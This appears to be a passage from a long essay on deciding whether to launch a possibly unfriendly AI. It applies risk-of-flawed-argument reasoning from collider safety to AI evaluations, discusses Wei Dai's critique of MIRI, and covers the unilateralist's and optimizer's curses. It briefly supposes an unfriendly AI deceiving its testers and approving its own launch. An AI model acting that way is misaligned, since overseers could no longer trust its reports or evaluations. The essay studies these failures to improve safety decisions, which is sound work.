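The same applies when experts call a disaster impossible, which only means that P(X|A) is zero. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee shortly after the war that igniting the atmosphere seemed "extremely unlikely". By the 1970s, when he wrote that it was "simply impossible", he had much better reasons, including the Oak Ridge measurements and the explosion of far bigger bombs. These lowered the chance that the original argument was flawed, which the second term measures.

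### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimate the frequency of serious flaws partly from retraction rates. Biomedical journals retract about 6 in 100,000 papers, but one statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

A risk estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though a wrong dose can kill a patient. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a one-in-a-thousand chance of error for each simple calculation in a risk estimate.

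Nuclear power may be a closer comparison to particle physics than drug charts are, because nuclear engineers make explicit claims about very rare disasters. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) contrasts claims of one failure per million years of operation with the record of at least one incident in about 15,000 reactor-years. If the claimed rate had applied to every reactor, the chance of any failure by now would have been only about 1.5%. The comparison is rough, since nobody made that claim for every reactor, but it suggests that experts can be wrong about rare disasters by a large factor.

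Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, because each can fail separately. The argument is sound only if the theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M) and the calculations are correct (C), so

P(A) = P(T)·P(M|T)·P(C).

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of failed theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which the Earth loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside it. A failed calculation caused the loss of a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

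The failed model is more worrying because it came from the successors of the people who had assessed Trinity. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, about two to four times the prediction, because they had neglected reactions involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed a member of its crew. The scientists made this error even though they understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high.

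An individual's estimate could be even further off. The chemist George Kistiakowsky watched the Trinity test from a mound of earth five miles away because he expected a yield of about one kiloton. The actual yield was 18.6 kilotons, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

The collider reports had flaws too. The argument from exploding stars needs about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to rule out.

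Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival is biased evidence. Only people on surviving planets can look at the record, so they would see a safe history even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this by considering when the Earth formed. If planet-destroying disasters were common, observers should tend to live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their correction contained a fundamental error.

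### What follows for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues asked when the LHC would be an acceptable risk. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept, say, 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume it was that low without a substantive argument.

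They concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final word, and that a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics should estimate the missing quantities. They did not claim that the LHC was dangerous. They correctly predicted that CERN would go ahead without these estimates.

The 0.15% is the weakest part of their case. If a safety argument fails, we fall back on our earlier estimate of the danger, and these dangers were speculative. Kent lists five things that must all be true for a strangelet to destroy the Earth. The last two are plausible if the first three hold. If each of the first three has a one-in-ten chance, which most physicists would consider generous, and the last two are treated as certain, the risk is 0.1%. That is below the limit even without the safety report. If each of the first three has a one-in-five chance, the risk is 0.8%, well above the limit.

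The risk estimate also depends on what counts as a flaw. Kent's own paper misstated one of the risk limits by a factor of two until a correction in 2015, and Horgan's article misstates Compton's figure as one in three million. Neither mistake put anyone in danger. If we count mistakes like these, flaws are common but very few of them lead to disaster. The chance of disaster per flaw is much higher only if we limit the count to mistakes that hide a real danger, which are rare. Combining the 11% error rate from journals with that higher chance would greatly exaggerate the risk.

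### The same calculation for an AI

The formula works just as well for the probability of a good outcome. Suppose an evaluation reports a stated confidence c that an AI is friendly. The builders give the evaluation a weight w, which is their probability that it is sound. If it isn't, they fall back on a base rate b, such as how often comparable AIs turn out to be friendly. Their credence should be

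**credence = wc + (1 − w)b.**

They should run the AI if this is at least p\*. Solving for c gives the stated confidence they need:

**c = (p\* − (1 − w)b) / w.**

As an illustration, suppose the base rate is 20% and p\* is 90%. Builders who trust their evaluation completely need a result of at least 90%. If w is 0.9, they need (0.90 − 0.02)/0.9, or about 98%. If w is 0.8, they would need 107.5%, so no result from an evaluation of this quality could justify running the AI.

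Suppose the builders are desperate and p\* is only 10%. With w = 0.8, they need a stated confidence of (0.10 − 0.04)/0.8, or 7.5%, which is lower than the 10% they would need if they fully trusted the evaluation.

| Required probability (p\*) | Stated confidence needed if w = 1 | If w = 0.95 | If w = 0.9 | If w = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 9.5% | 8.9% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
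| 50% | 50% | 52% | 53% | 57.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 98% | impossible |
| 99% | 99% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Distrust of the evaluation moves the builders' credence towards the base rate but doesn't change p\*. If the base rate is below p\*, distrust makes them less willing to run the AI, and only a higher stated confidence can make up for that. If the base rate is above p\*, they would run the AI without any evaluation, and a discouraging result they only half believe may not stop them.

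The 99% requirement in the last row is the hardest to satisfy. To meet it with a base rate of 20%, the builders must be at least 98.75% sure that their evaluation is sound, even if it gives a 100% probability that the AI is friendly.

The base rate b is the probability that the AI is friendly *given that the evaluation is unsound*, which may be well below the share of all comparable AIs that are friendly. An evaluation can be unsound because an unfriendly AI deceived its testers, and in that case b is zero. If b were 2% in the desperate case above, the stated confidence needed would rise from 7.5% to 12%, and distrusting the evaluation would again be a reason for more caution. Choosing a base rate for the designers of AI is difficult.

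### Could doubt make the danger look smaller?

When an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, doubting the argument should raise our estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Almost any figure we fall back on will be above one in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree that doubting an argument does not in general give us a reason to raise our estimate, since a flawed argument could be wrong in either direction.

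When an AI evaluation reports a 40% or 95% risk, the true risk could be higher or lower, so the objection has more force. Suppose testers report a 95% chance that an AI is unfriendly, and their evaluation deserves a weight of 0.8. If the remaining 0.2 goes to a base rate of 20% for friendliness, the AI's chance of being friendly is 8%, up from the 5% implied by the report. Distrusting an evaluation therefore doesn't always favour caution. It did in the collider debate because the physicists' stated confidence was already so close to 100%.

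Ord and colleagues also say that the correction hardly matters for moderate risks, since it might only raise a 10% risk to 10.001%. This assumes that the argument behind the risk estimate is about as reliable as good physics. With AI, the chance that an evaluation is flawed may be 10% or 20%, which is large enough to change the decision even when the stated risk is moderate.

### Can any argument be good enough?

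Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because any argument might be flawed. For example, we can't prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders and AIs are different because people have described how they might cause a disaster.

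"Probing the Improbable" also allows that its own argument may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should accept a report's estimate of a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. If the right figure in the other 10% of cases is one in a million, the average risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

A second argument can reduce this doubt but never remove it. Suppose two arguments each put the risk at one in a billion, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when no sound argument is left, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from about one in a million to about two in a billion.

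The physics paper behind CERN's 2008 report, by Giddings and Mangano, makes a series of arguments, each in case the previous one fails. It first argues that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, without harm. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

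But arguments are seldom fully independent. Bethe (1946) gave a second reason why a bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. The elements in them are also abundant in stars, which are much hotter than the air around a bomb, and they would have burned up there if they reacted easily. He called this only supplementary evidence, because our knowledge of temperatures inside stars is itself theoretical. Kent similarly notes that the limits for strangelets based on the Moon and the stars rely on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) states that its comparison with cosmic rays assumes special relativity. That theory is very well tested, but if it failed here, every such comparison would be in doubt.

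If one flaw in ten affects both of the arguments in the example above, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand instead of one in a million. The total risk is then about one in ten million, which is a tenth of the risk with a single argument but about fifty times the risk with two independent ones.

For the AI with a required probability of 90%, a second evaluation can be enough to justify running it. When the builders had only one evaluation and gave it a weight of 0.8, no stated confidence was high enough. Suppose they commission another of the same quality, both report the same confidence, and one sound evaluation is enough to support that confidence. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both evaluations are unsound is 4%, and a stated confidence of about 93% is enough. If half the flaws in one also affect the other, that chance is 10%, and the stated confidence must be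 at least 98%.

The second evaluation is therefore much more useful if it comes from different people using different methods. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other's work in turn. They also recommend checking whether the same reasoning correctly predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, since nobody can test a prediction about the end of the world and then use the result. Kent would also involve experts with no stake in the project and have everyone agree on a limit for acceptable risk before seeing the estimate.

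## Can a design team trust its own proof of safety?

The collider physicists published their safety arguments, so outsiders could look for mistakes in them. A small team building an AI in secret would have to find its own mistakes. Some might be philosophical mistakes, which no experiment would expose.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), usually spoke of MIRI, or a team much like it, building the friendly AI (FAI). In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has also worked on decision theory, asked how such a team could ever know that it had succeeded.

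### The outside view of philosophy

A couple planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by listing the jobs and adding up the days, which is the *inside view*. They can also ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, which is the *outside view*. The neighbours' kitchens are the *reference class*, and the time they typically took is the base rate. The outside view often gives the better estimate, because the couple's list leaves out every problem they didn't foresee.

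A design team takes the inside view when it checks its proof of safety step by step. Wei Dai instead considered how well people have solved similar problems. The design of a friendly AI contains assumptions about what is good, what counts as a person and how a rational agent should make decisions. Once the AI is powerful enough, many of those assumptions may govern the world permanently. Philosophers have hardly ever agreed on a final answer to an important question, so a team is unlikely to get all its assumptions right.

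A design team is also unlikely to notice its mistake, because a wrong theory of value can go on looking right to the people who believe it, whereas a badly designed bridge may crack. Wei Dai told Yudkowsky that his fear about MIRI's work on the problems was that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly," not that MIRI would fail to solve them and waste its donors' money.

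One reply in the discussion of Wei Dai's post quoted the philosopher David Chalmers on a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers. On the major questions, those who took a side typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. At a 70–30 split, at most 70% can be right. If a design depended on five such questions, and a typical philosopher answered each independently, they would have at most a 17% chance of getting all five right. A team that wants to be 90% sure of all five answers has to be about 98% sure of each.

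These figures may be too pessimistic, since a good team might do better than a typical philosopher and some wrong answers might not affect what the AI does. But they show how quickly moderate doubts about separate assumptions add up.

Another commenter thought Wei Dai's reference class was unfair. When philosophers solve a problem, people stop calling it philosophy and hand it to a science, so only the unsolved problems are left to count. Chalmers accepts that we should pick the big questions by how important they were in the past. He predicts that philosophy would still show much less agreement than other fields, but nobody has the surveys from 1711 or 1811 needed to test this.

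Wei Dai answered that the problems that left philosophy were mostly ones where people could check a proposed solution by a proof or an experiment. The problems in designing a friendly AI don't seem to be like that. The commenter replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will be easy. That's a fair point about whether a team should try to solve them. But a team deciding whether to launch needs to know whether it *has* solved them, so the right comparison is with problems that lack a reliable check.

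### A team that is prepared to stop

Wei Dai was responding to Carl Shulman, by then a researcher at MIRI, who had suggested that a well-run team would demand a very high standard of proof and allow for its own biases. Shulman wrote that one of the main reasons to set up a small team was that it could abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire".

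Wei Dai asked why a design team should aim for a standard of proof that it could predictably never reach. A team that recognises it has fallen short will stop, which is safe but leaves the world without a friendly AI, while a team that doesn't will launch an AI it wrongly believes it has proven safe.

A team's willingness to stop helps less when its review passes more unfriendly designs. Suppose half of all designs are friendly, and the review passes 95% of those. If it also passes 20% of unfriendly designs, then out of 200 designs it passes 95 friendly ones and 20 unfriendly ones, so a design that passes has an 83% chance of being friendly. If the review passes 50% of unfriendly designs, that chance falls to 66%.

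In general, if a share f of designs is friendly and the review passes a share m of the unfriendly ones, a pass means that the probability of friendliness is

**0.95f / (0.95f + m(1 − f)).**

| Share of designs that are friendly (f) | Review passes 1% of unfriendly designs | Passes 5% | Passes 20% | Passes 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 66% |
| 10% | 91% | 68% | 35% | 17% |
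| 1% | 49% | 16% | 5% | 2% |

If the same people review the design again using the same methods, they will mostly miss the same things. A second review with the same error rates would raise the team's credence from 83% to 96% only if its errors were independent of the first review's. Suppose 15 of the 20 percentage points come from designs with a flaw this team can't detect. Those designs will pass every time, so repeating the review can't raise the team's credence above 86%.

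Stopping also has to mean giving up for good, rather than moving on to the next design. Suppose a team's designs are friendly one time in ten, and its review passes 20% of the unfriendly ones. If the team launched its first design without review, the risk of an unfriendly AI would be 90%. If it launches that design only after a pass and otherwise gives up for good, the risk falls to 18%. At its best, Shulman's proposal offers this large improvement.

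But if the team replaces each rejected design with another until one passes, it will eventually launch something, and the risk is 65%. Learning from the rejections could lower this risk by improving later designs, or raise it if the team patches the faults its reviewers noticed but leaves the ones they can't see.

### Whose record counts?

Yudkowsky thought Wei Dai was exaggerating how hard the problems were. He expected the real answers to "fit on a page or less" once people had cleared up their confusion. This fits the method of his essay *Dissolving the Question* (2008), which warns against philosophers' habit of trying to answer whatever question someone gives them. He wanted to keep working on free will until there no longer seemed to be a question, instead of weighing the arguments for and against it.

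Wei Dai replied that a short answer can still be hard to find. Computer scientists have long asked whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The answer is yes or no, but nobody has proved which. Computer scientists would recognise a valid proof if they had one, but Wei Dai thought that in philosophy people can only gain confidence slowly, by repeatedly trying and failing to find holes in an idea.

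The feeling that no question is left is also weak evidence. Someone who has talked themselves into a mistake can have the same feeling.

Yudkowsky also denied that he belonged in the same reference class as the philosophers who can't agree, because their ways of thinking seemed to him completely unlike his own. He gave more weight to Gary Drescher, who had explained free will the same way he had. Yudkowsky said he would be nervous if he discovered that Drescher had also spent decades on a test for whether a computation is a person, using the methods Yudkowsky intended to use, even though that would be only one case.

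Wei Dai asked why the class should be so small. Very capable people had devised utilitarianism and *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence, and had missed problems that others found later. Wei Dai had independently reached some of Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory and still saw unresolved paradoxes in them. Drescher wasn't highly confident of those ideas either. Yudkowsky had often said he had solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean, but Wei Dai found the solution unsatisfactory and had explained why in several posts.

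Wei Dai's argument is stronger. Almost everyone about to make a mistake can point to some way they differ from the people who made it before. Such a difference justifies a different base rate only if it has predicted success in cases that others could check. Yudkowsky's own record is a natural place to look, and it includes a plan from the late 1990s that he later decided would have destroyed the world. He deserves credit for finding that mistake himself, but it took him years, and a team that has launched an irreversible AI may not have that long.

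But choosing a reference class is difficult. Yudkowsky's rule was to prefer the outside view when problems are causally similar, people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, suggested using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance and adjusting the result for what is special about the case.

Suppose a team treats its design as partly like a philosophical theory, with a 10% chance of being right, and partly like a mathematical proof, with a 95% chance. If the team gives the philosophical comparison 80% of the weight, the base rate is 27%. If it weights the two equally, the base rate is 52.5%. After the design passes a review that lets through 20% of unfriendly designs, the first estimate rises to 64% and the second to 84%. A team that requires 80% would launch the same AI only under the second weighting, so it should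 choose the weights before it knows what estimate they produce.

The team must also avoid counting its review twice. The 10% here has to describe theories that nobody has checked yet. If it described theories that had already passed their authors' careful checks, it would already account for the team's own review, and passing that review would be no reason to raise it.

### Designs that need less philosophy

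Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then working with MIRI, doubted that a good outcome required solving these philosophical problems. In his view, builders could aim for an AI that pursues what people would have chosen if they had thought for longer, or one that leaves people in control so they can make further choices later. Whether the AI was following their wishes would then be an empirical question, though a hard one to test. He asked Wei Dai to name a single philosophical problem that people had to solve before human-level AI.

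Wei Dai said he couldn't name one, because he thought there were many possible designs, each with its own hard problems. Christiano's design, for example, would have to specify what "thought for longer" or "in control" means. An advanced AI can't avoid influencing people's options and choices, so it isn't obvious when they are still in control.

Similarly, a commenter elsewhere in the discussion proposed a goal that seemed easier to define, preserving the human species as biologists classify it. Someone immediately asked how many genes a person could change through gene therapy before they no longer counted as human.

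Christiano answered that people can achieve something without defining it formally. He also argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so it would be surprising if all of them required solving the same kind of impossible problem. Wei Dai was no more optimistic about hard empirical questions, such as which security holes a program contains, and later worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because it had received far less criticism.

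Christiano's reply is the best answer to Wei Dai's challenge because it changes the design instead of claiming that the designers are exempt from it. A design that depends on only one disputed philosophical answer has up to a 70% chance of getting it right, compared with a 17% chance of getting all five right for the design that depended on five. A wrong answer also does less damage if people can correct the AI afterwards. But neither Christiano nor Wei Dai showed how many hard assumptions a real design of this kind would contain, and one wrong assumption about control could leave people unable to correct the others.

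### Checks from outside the team

Wei Dai returned to the argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). MIRI had given up its plan by then, mainly because aligning an AI had proved technically harder than it hoped. Wei Dai argued that there were good enough reasons to reject the plan in 2013, and that these would have been sufficient even if the technical work had been easy. In his view, a small team that had to work quickly and in secret couldn't check its work well enough. He recalled asking Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

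Wei Dai compared the problem with cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that certain systems are secure and the whole field has had the chance and the incentive to find errors. Some of those systems were widely used for years before they turned out to be insecure. The proofs had relied on a false assumption, for instance about what an attacker could do.

A proof that an AI is friendly could fail in the same way. It might correctly show that the AI will pursue a certain goal without establishing whether people should want that goal.

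A commenter replied that this argument proves too much. Many amateurs are wrongly confident in the security of their systems, but an expert can still know that a system is secure in certain respects. The commenter thought a design for a limited, task-focused AI could justify a launch if it survived comprehensive scrutiny.

Wei Dai said he could be more comfortable with that, though still worried, if thousands of first-rate researchers did the scrutiny over years or decades. He had in mind something like the public process the US standards agency NIST uses to choose encryption methods. By then the two of them were fairly close in their views. The expert in the commenter's example can trust a system because a large field has spent decades trying to break others like it, but MIRI's team would have had nothing comparable to rely on.

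### Letting the AI decide whether to run

Designers who can't trust their own judgement could try asking the AI. Readers of Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* discussed this in 2012. A commenter called XiXiDu thought that trying to build a friendly AI was too risky, because a botched attempt might keep people alive in terrible conditions. Another reader wondered whether an intelligence could judge such arguments more reliably than people do.

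Vladimir Nesov, who had defended desperate launches in 2008, developed the idea. The AI's design would include a procedure for answering "Should I run?", and the answer should replace the designers' judgement if it was more reliable. Designers of a friendly AI don't write specific moral verdicts into its program, because they expect it to work out better ones. Nesov thought deciding never to run the AI was like writing the answer "No" into its program.

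A user named steven0461 objected that a team that botched the AI would probably have botched this procedure too. Nesov agreed but pointed out that even a coin toss has a 50% chance of being right. The procedure should be judged by how much trust it deserves compared with going without it.

The last column of the table shows the coin toss, where an unfriendly AI approves its own launch half the time. Suppose half of all designs are friendly and a friendly AI approves its own launch 95% of the time. Approval then raises the probability of friendliness from 50% to 66%. If the design has already passed a human review that lets through 20% of unfriendly designs, and the errors are independent, approval raises the probability from 83% to 90%.

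But an unfriendly AI that wanted to run wouldn't answer at random. If it always said yes, its approval would be worthless. The procedure helps only if an AI with bad aims can recognise that they are bad and will admit it.

An AI might be able to tell its designers that they had given it a faulty definition of what is good. It could learn from other evidence what people actually want and report that the two didn't match, as long as its faulty aims didn't also control the report. The designers would need a way to keep the reporting part of the AI honest, and a way to let the AI think about the question without giving it the power to act. Both are difficult parts of the original problem of making an AI friendly.

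The safest way to use the AI's answer would be as a veto. A "no" would stop the launch, while a "yes" wouldn't change the decision reached by human review. This can't make the builders more likely to launch an unfriendly AI unless they review it less carefully or keep adjusting it until it says yes.

Nesov's bolder suggestion is that the AI's judgement should replace the designers'. This needs evidence that the AI judges better than they do, and the designers would have to assess that evidence with the same judgement they had doubted.

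### A higher bar, a different design or no launch

The outside view lowers the team's confidence, so the team needs stronger evidence to reach the required probability, p\*. If one design in ten is friendly and p\* is 90%, the review must let through no more than about 1.2% of unfriendly designs.

A team could try to measure how often its reviewers miss philosophical errors by having outsiders plant some in trial designs. The reviewers would have to catch about 250 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss no more than 1.2%. The test would be useful, and a poor result should rule out a launch. A perfect score would be weaker evidence, because outsiders can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of.

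The case for a different design is stronger. Much of Wei Dai's argument depends on the team's answers becoming permanent, and one commenter asked whether they had to be permanent. If an AI leaves the hardest questions open, its makers don't need to have answered them. People may disagree about how far such a design is possible, but a team with a choice should prefer it to a design that requires a correct theory of value from the start.

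If a small, secretive team has only a permanent design, and people can wait safely, the team shouldn't launch, because its own review can't supply the missing confidence. In 2013 Wei Dai wanted MIRI to focus on training safety experts for many AI projects and pushing for regulation. That October, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, who helped direct large charitable grants, asked whether MIRI should aim mainly to build its own AI or to produce research that everyone could use.

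An emergency makes the decision harder because the outside view also applies to rivals. A critic of Wei Dai's 2025 post argued that a large international project would also improvise its ethics and overlook hidden problems, and might well do worse than MIRI. By Legg's 2008 argument, a team with a 35% chance of having a friendly AI should still go first if a rival with a 5% chance is certain to launch.

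The commenter who thought Wei Dai's argument proved too much similarly held that nobody should build such an AI, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Wei Dai wouldn't endorse even that, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless.

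## Several teams, several designs: why the most optimistic judgement is the one acted on

A single team can misjudge its own design, but the danger grows when several teams could each launch an AI, because only one of them has to decide to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even well-meaning groups in this position act too often. If any member can take a step alone, the member who most overestimates its value will usually take it. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

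One of their examples is the rabbits of Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who released some in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits soon became the country's most hated pests.

### Five teams and one unfriendly AI

In the model, N teams consider the same step, which has the same value V whoever takes it. For an AI, V is the value of running it minus the value of not running it. Each team estimates V with a random error, independent of the other teams' errors, and runs the AI if its estimate is above zero. Suppose V is really negative and each team has a probability p of wrongly thinking it is positive. All the teams hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

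**1 − (1 − p)^N.**

If five teams each wrongly approve an unfriendly AI 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one runs it. To bring that chance down to 10%, each team must cut its error rate to about 2%.

The teams in this model all want the common good, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further from the truth in a bigger group. If the teams averaged their estimates instead, a bigger group would get closer to the truth.

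Strict testing is less of a drawback for a group of teams than for a lone team. Suppose that a team can get its error rate down to 2% only by using a test that approves just 60% of friendly AIs. A lone team would reject two friendly AIs in five. If five independent teams each had a friendly AI, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them approved it.

### When the teams make the same mistakes

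Real teams read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If they always made the same mistakes, five teams would be no more dangerous than one, but a vote among them would be no safer than one team's judgement.

The table shows both effects for five teams that each approve an unfriendly AI 10% of the time. In the middle row, a shared flaw causes all five to err together 5% of the time, and their other errors are independent.

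| Share of errors in common | At least one team approves | A majority approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half | 28% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Researchers have measured this overlap in AI models that judge other models' answers. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then k judges are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

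*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones on one dataset and 2.9 on a dataset about safety. Using different model families, prompts or training runs didn't remove the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 numerical estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

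Human teams may overlap more or less than these models do.

### The best-looking of ten designs

A single team can have a similar problem when it compares several designs. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value is on average worse than it looks, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because choosing the highest estimate favours designs whose value was overestimated as well as designs that are good.

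Their simplest case has several equally good options, each estimated with the same amount of random error. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error when there are three options, and 1.54 when there are ten (reproduced in Ben-Haim 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*).

Suppose each design has a 70% chance of being friendly, and the team's estimates of that chance have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest of three estimates will be about 78% or 79%, and the highest of ten about 85%. If the required probability is 80%, a team with one design has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the design is good enough. A team with ten designs has an 82% chance of making that mistake about at least one of them. Five such teams would have 50 chances to make it.

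The disappointment is smaller when some designs really are better than others. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations, and the team picks the best option 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, put right.)

The best-looking design may therefore still be the right one to pick. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between finding the best option and estimating how good it is, two tasks that need different corrections. A team deciding whether to launch needs the estimate, because it has to compare that design with launching nothing.

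### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the team believed about such designs beforehand, using Bayes' rule. *SAGE* (2026), which applies the method to AI prompts, gives the formula for normally distributed values and errors:

**adjusted estimate = μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²).**

Here y is the original estimate, μ is the average for designs of this kind, τ is how much the designs really differ and s is the standard deviation of the error. A less reliable estimate moves closer to the base rate, μ, as in the earlier formula for credence.

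The winning design looked 85% safe, the average was 70%, and the estimates had an error of 10 points. If the designs really differ by about 5 points, the adjusted estimate is 73%, which is below the required 80%, so the team shouldn't launch. If they differ by about 20 points, the adjusted estimate is 82%, and the team can launch. After this correction, the team doesn't need to subtract anything more for having looked at ten designs.

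The correction can also change which design looks best. Suppose the designs differ by about 10 points. One is rated 88% after a brief test with an error of 15 points, and another is rated 82% after a thorough test with an error of 3. The adjusted estimates are 76% and 81%, so the second design is the better choice.

Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing where the starting probabilities come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that people who are unsure usually assume too wide a range of true values, so their correction is too small.

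It also describes an alternative that needs no starting probabilities. The team picks a design with one set of tests, then estimates its safety with a fresh, independent set and ignores the first score. The second score is accurate on average if the fresh tests are unbiased. But if the team uses the second score to choose again, the chosen design's score will again tend to be too high.

### What the remedies ask of a confident team

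Bostrom and colleagues propose countering the unilateralist's curse with a *principle of conformity*, under which each member of a group becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The teams could share their evidence and reasoning. But each team would have to show its work to rivals, including some it may not know about, and the details of a powerful AI may be dangerous to share. Even fully informed people often still disagree.

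A team could instead discount its own judgement without talking to anyone. Its decision to launch makes a difference only if every other team holds back, so it should ask how likely the AI is to be friendly in that case. Suppose half of all AIs are friendly, and each team approves 95% of friendly ones and 10% of unfriendly ones. A team that approves an AI can be 90% confident, on its own evidence, that the AI is friendly. If one other independent team has rejected the same AI, the probability that it is friendly falls to 35%. If four have rejected it, the probability falls to about one in 11,000.

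Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stricter teams should be when the AI is as likely to be good as bad and the teams' errors in estimating its value are as large as the real variation in that value. A lone team should launch if its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two teams and to one standard deviation for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it is therefore a mistake to treat the curse as a flaw in collective action by agents of every kind. But to use this calculation, a team must know how many other teams there are and how reliable they are, and must trust them to be equally strict.

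An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers teams that each see only a red or green light, which is right 75% of the time. They may do best by acting on a green light only some of the time. With five teams, even odds and equal stakes either way, each should launch on 43% of green lights. At least one team would then launch in 86% of cases where the AI is good and 43% of cases where it is bad. If the teams launched on every green light, the figure for bad AIs would rise to 76%. A majority vote does much better than either policy, approving 90% of good AIs and only 10% of bad ones.

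The third remedy is to defer to the group. The team can still believe that it is right, but it doesn't act without the group's approval. The group might decide by law or by vote, and a team that can't contact the others could try to imagine how they would vote. American microbiologists agreed to something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could settle safety guidelines the following year.

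If only teams able to launch an AI can vote, the vote leaves out everyone who thought AI too dangerous to build. Letting everyone affected vote seems fairer, but they may lack the information to judge. A commenter on *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* points out that when only experts can see a danger, voting works only if the experts explain their reasons.

Deference is hardest for a team that has good evidence it can't share. The other teams can't tell it from one that is merely overconfident, and the team itself may not know which it is.

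### The danger of a veto

Giving every team a veto would prevent a single optimist from launching an AI, but it would also let a single pessimist block a friendly one. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the UN Security Council as an example.

The next table compares voting rules for five independent teams with the same error rates as before. Half of the AIs are friendly, a successful launch is worth 100 and the baseline is 90. The last two columns show the average points lost through wrong decisions, first if an unfriendly AI means extinction (0) and then if it means something far worse (−900).

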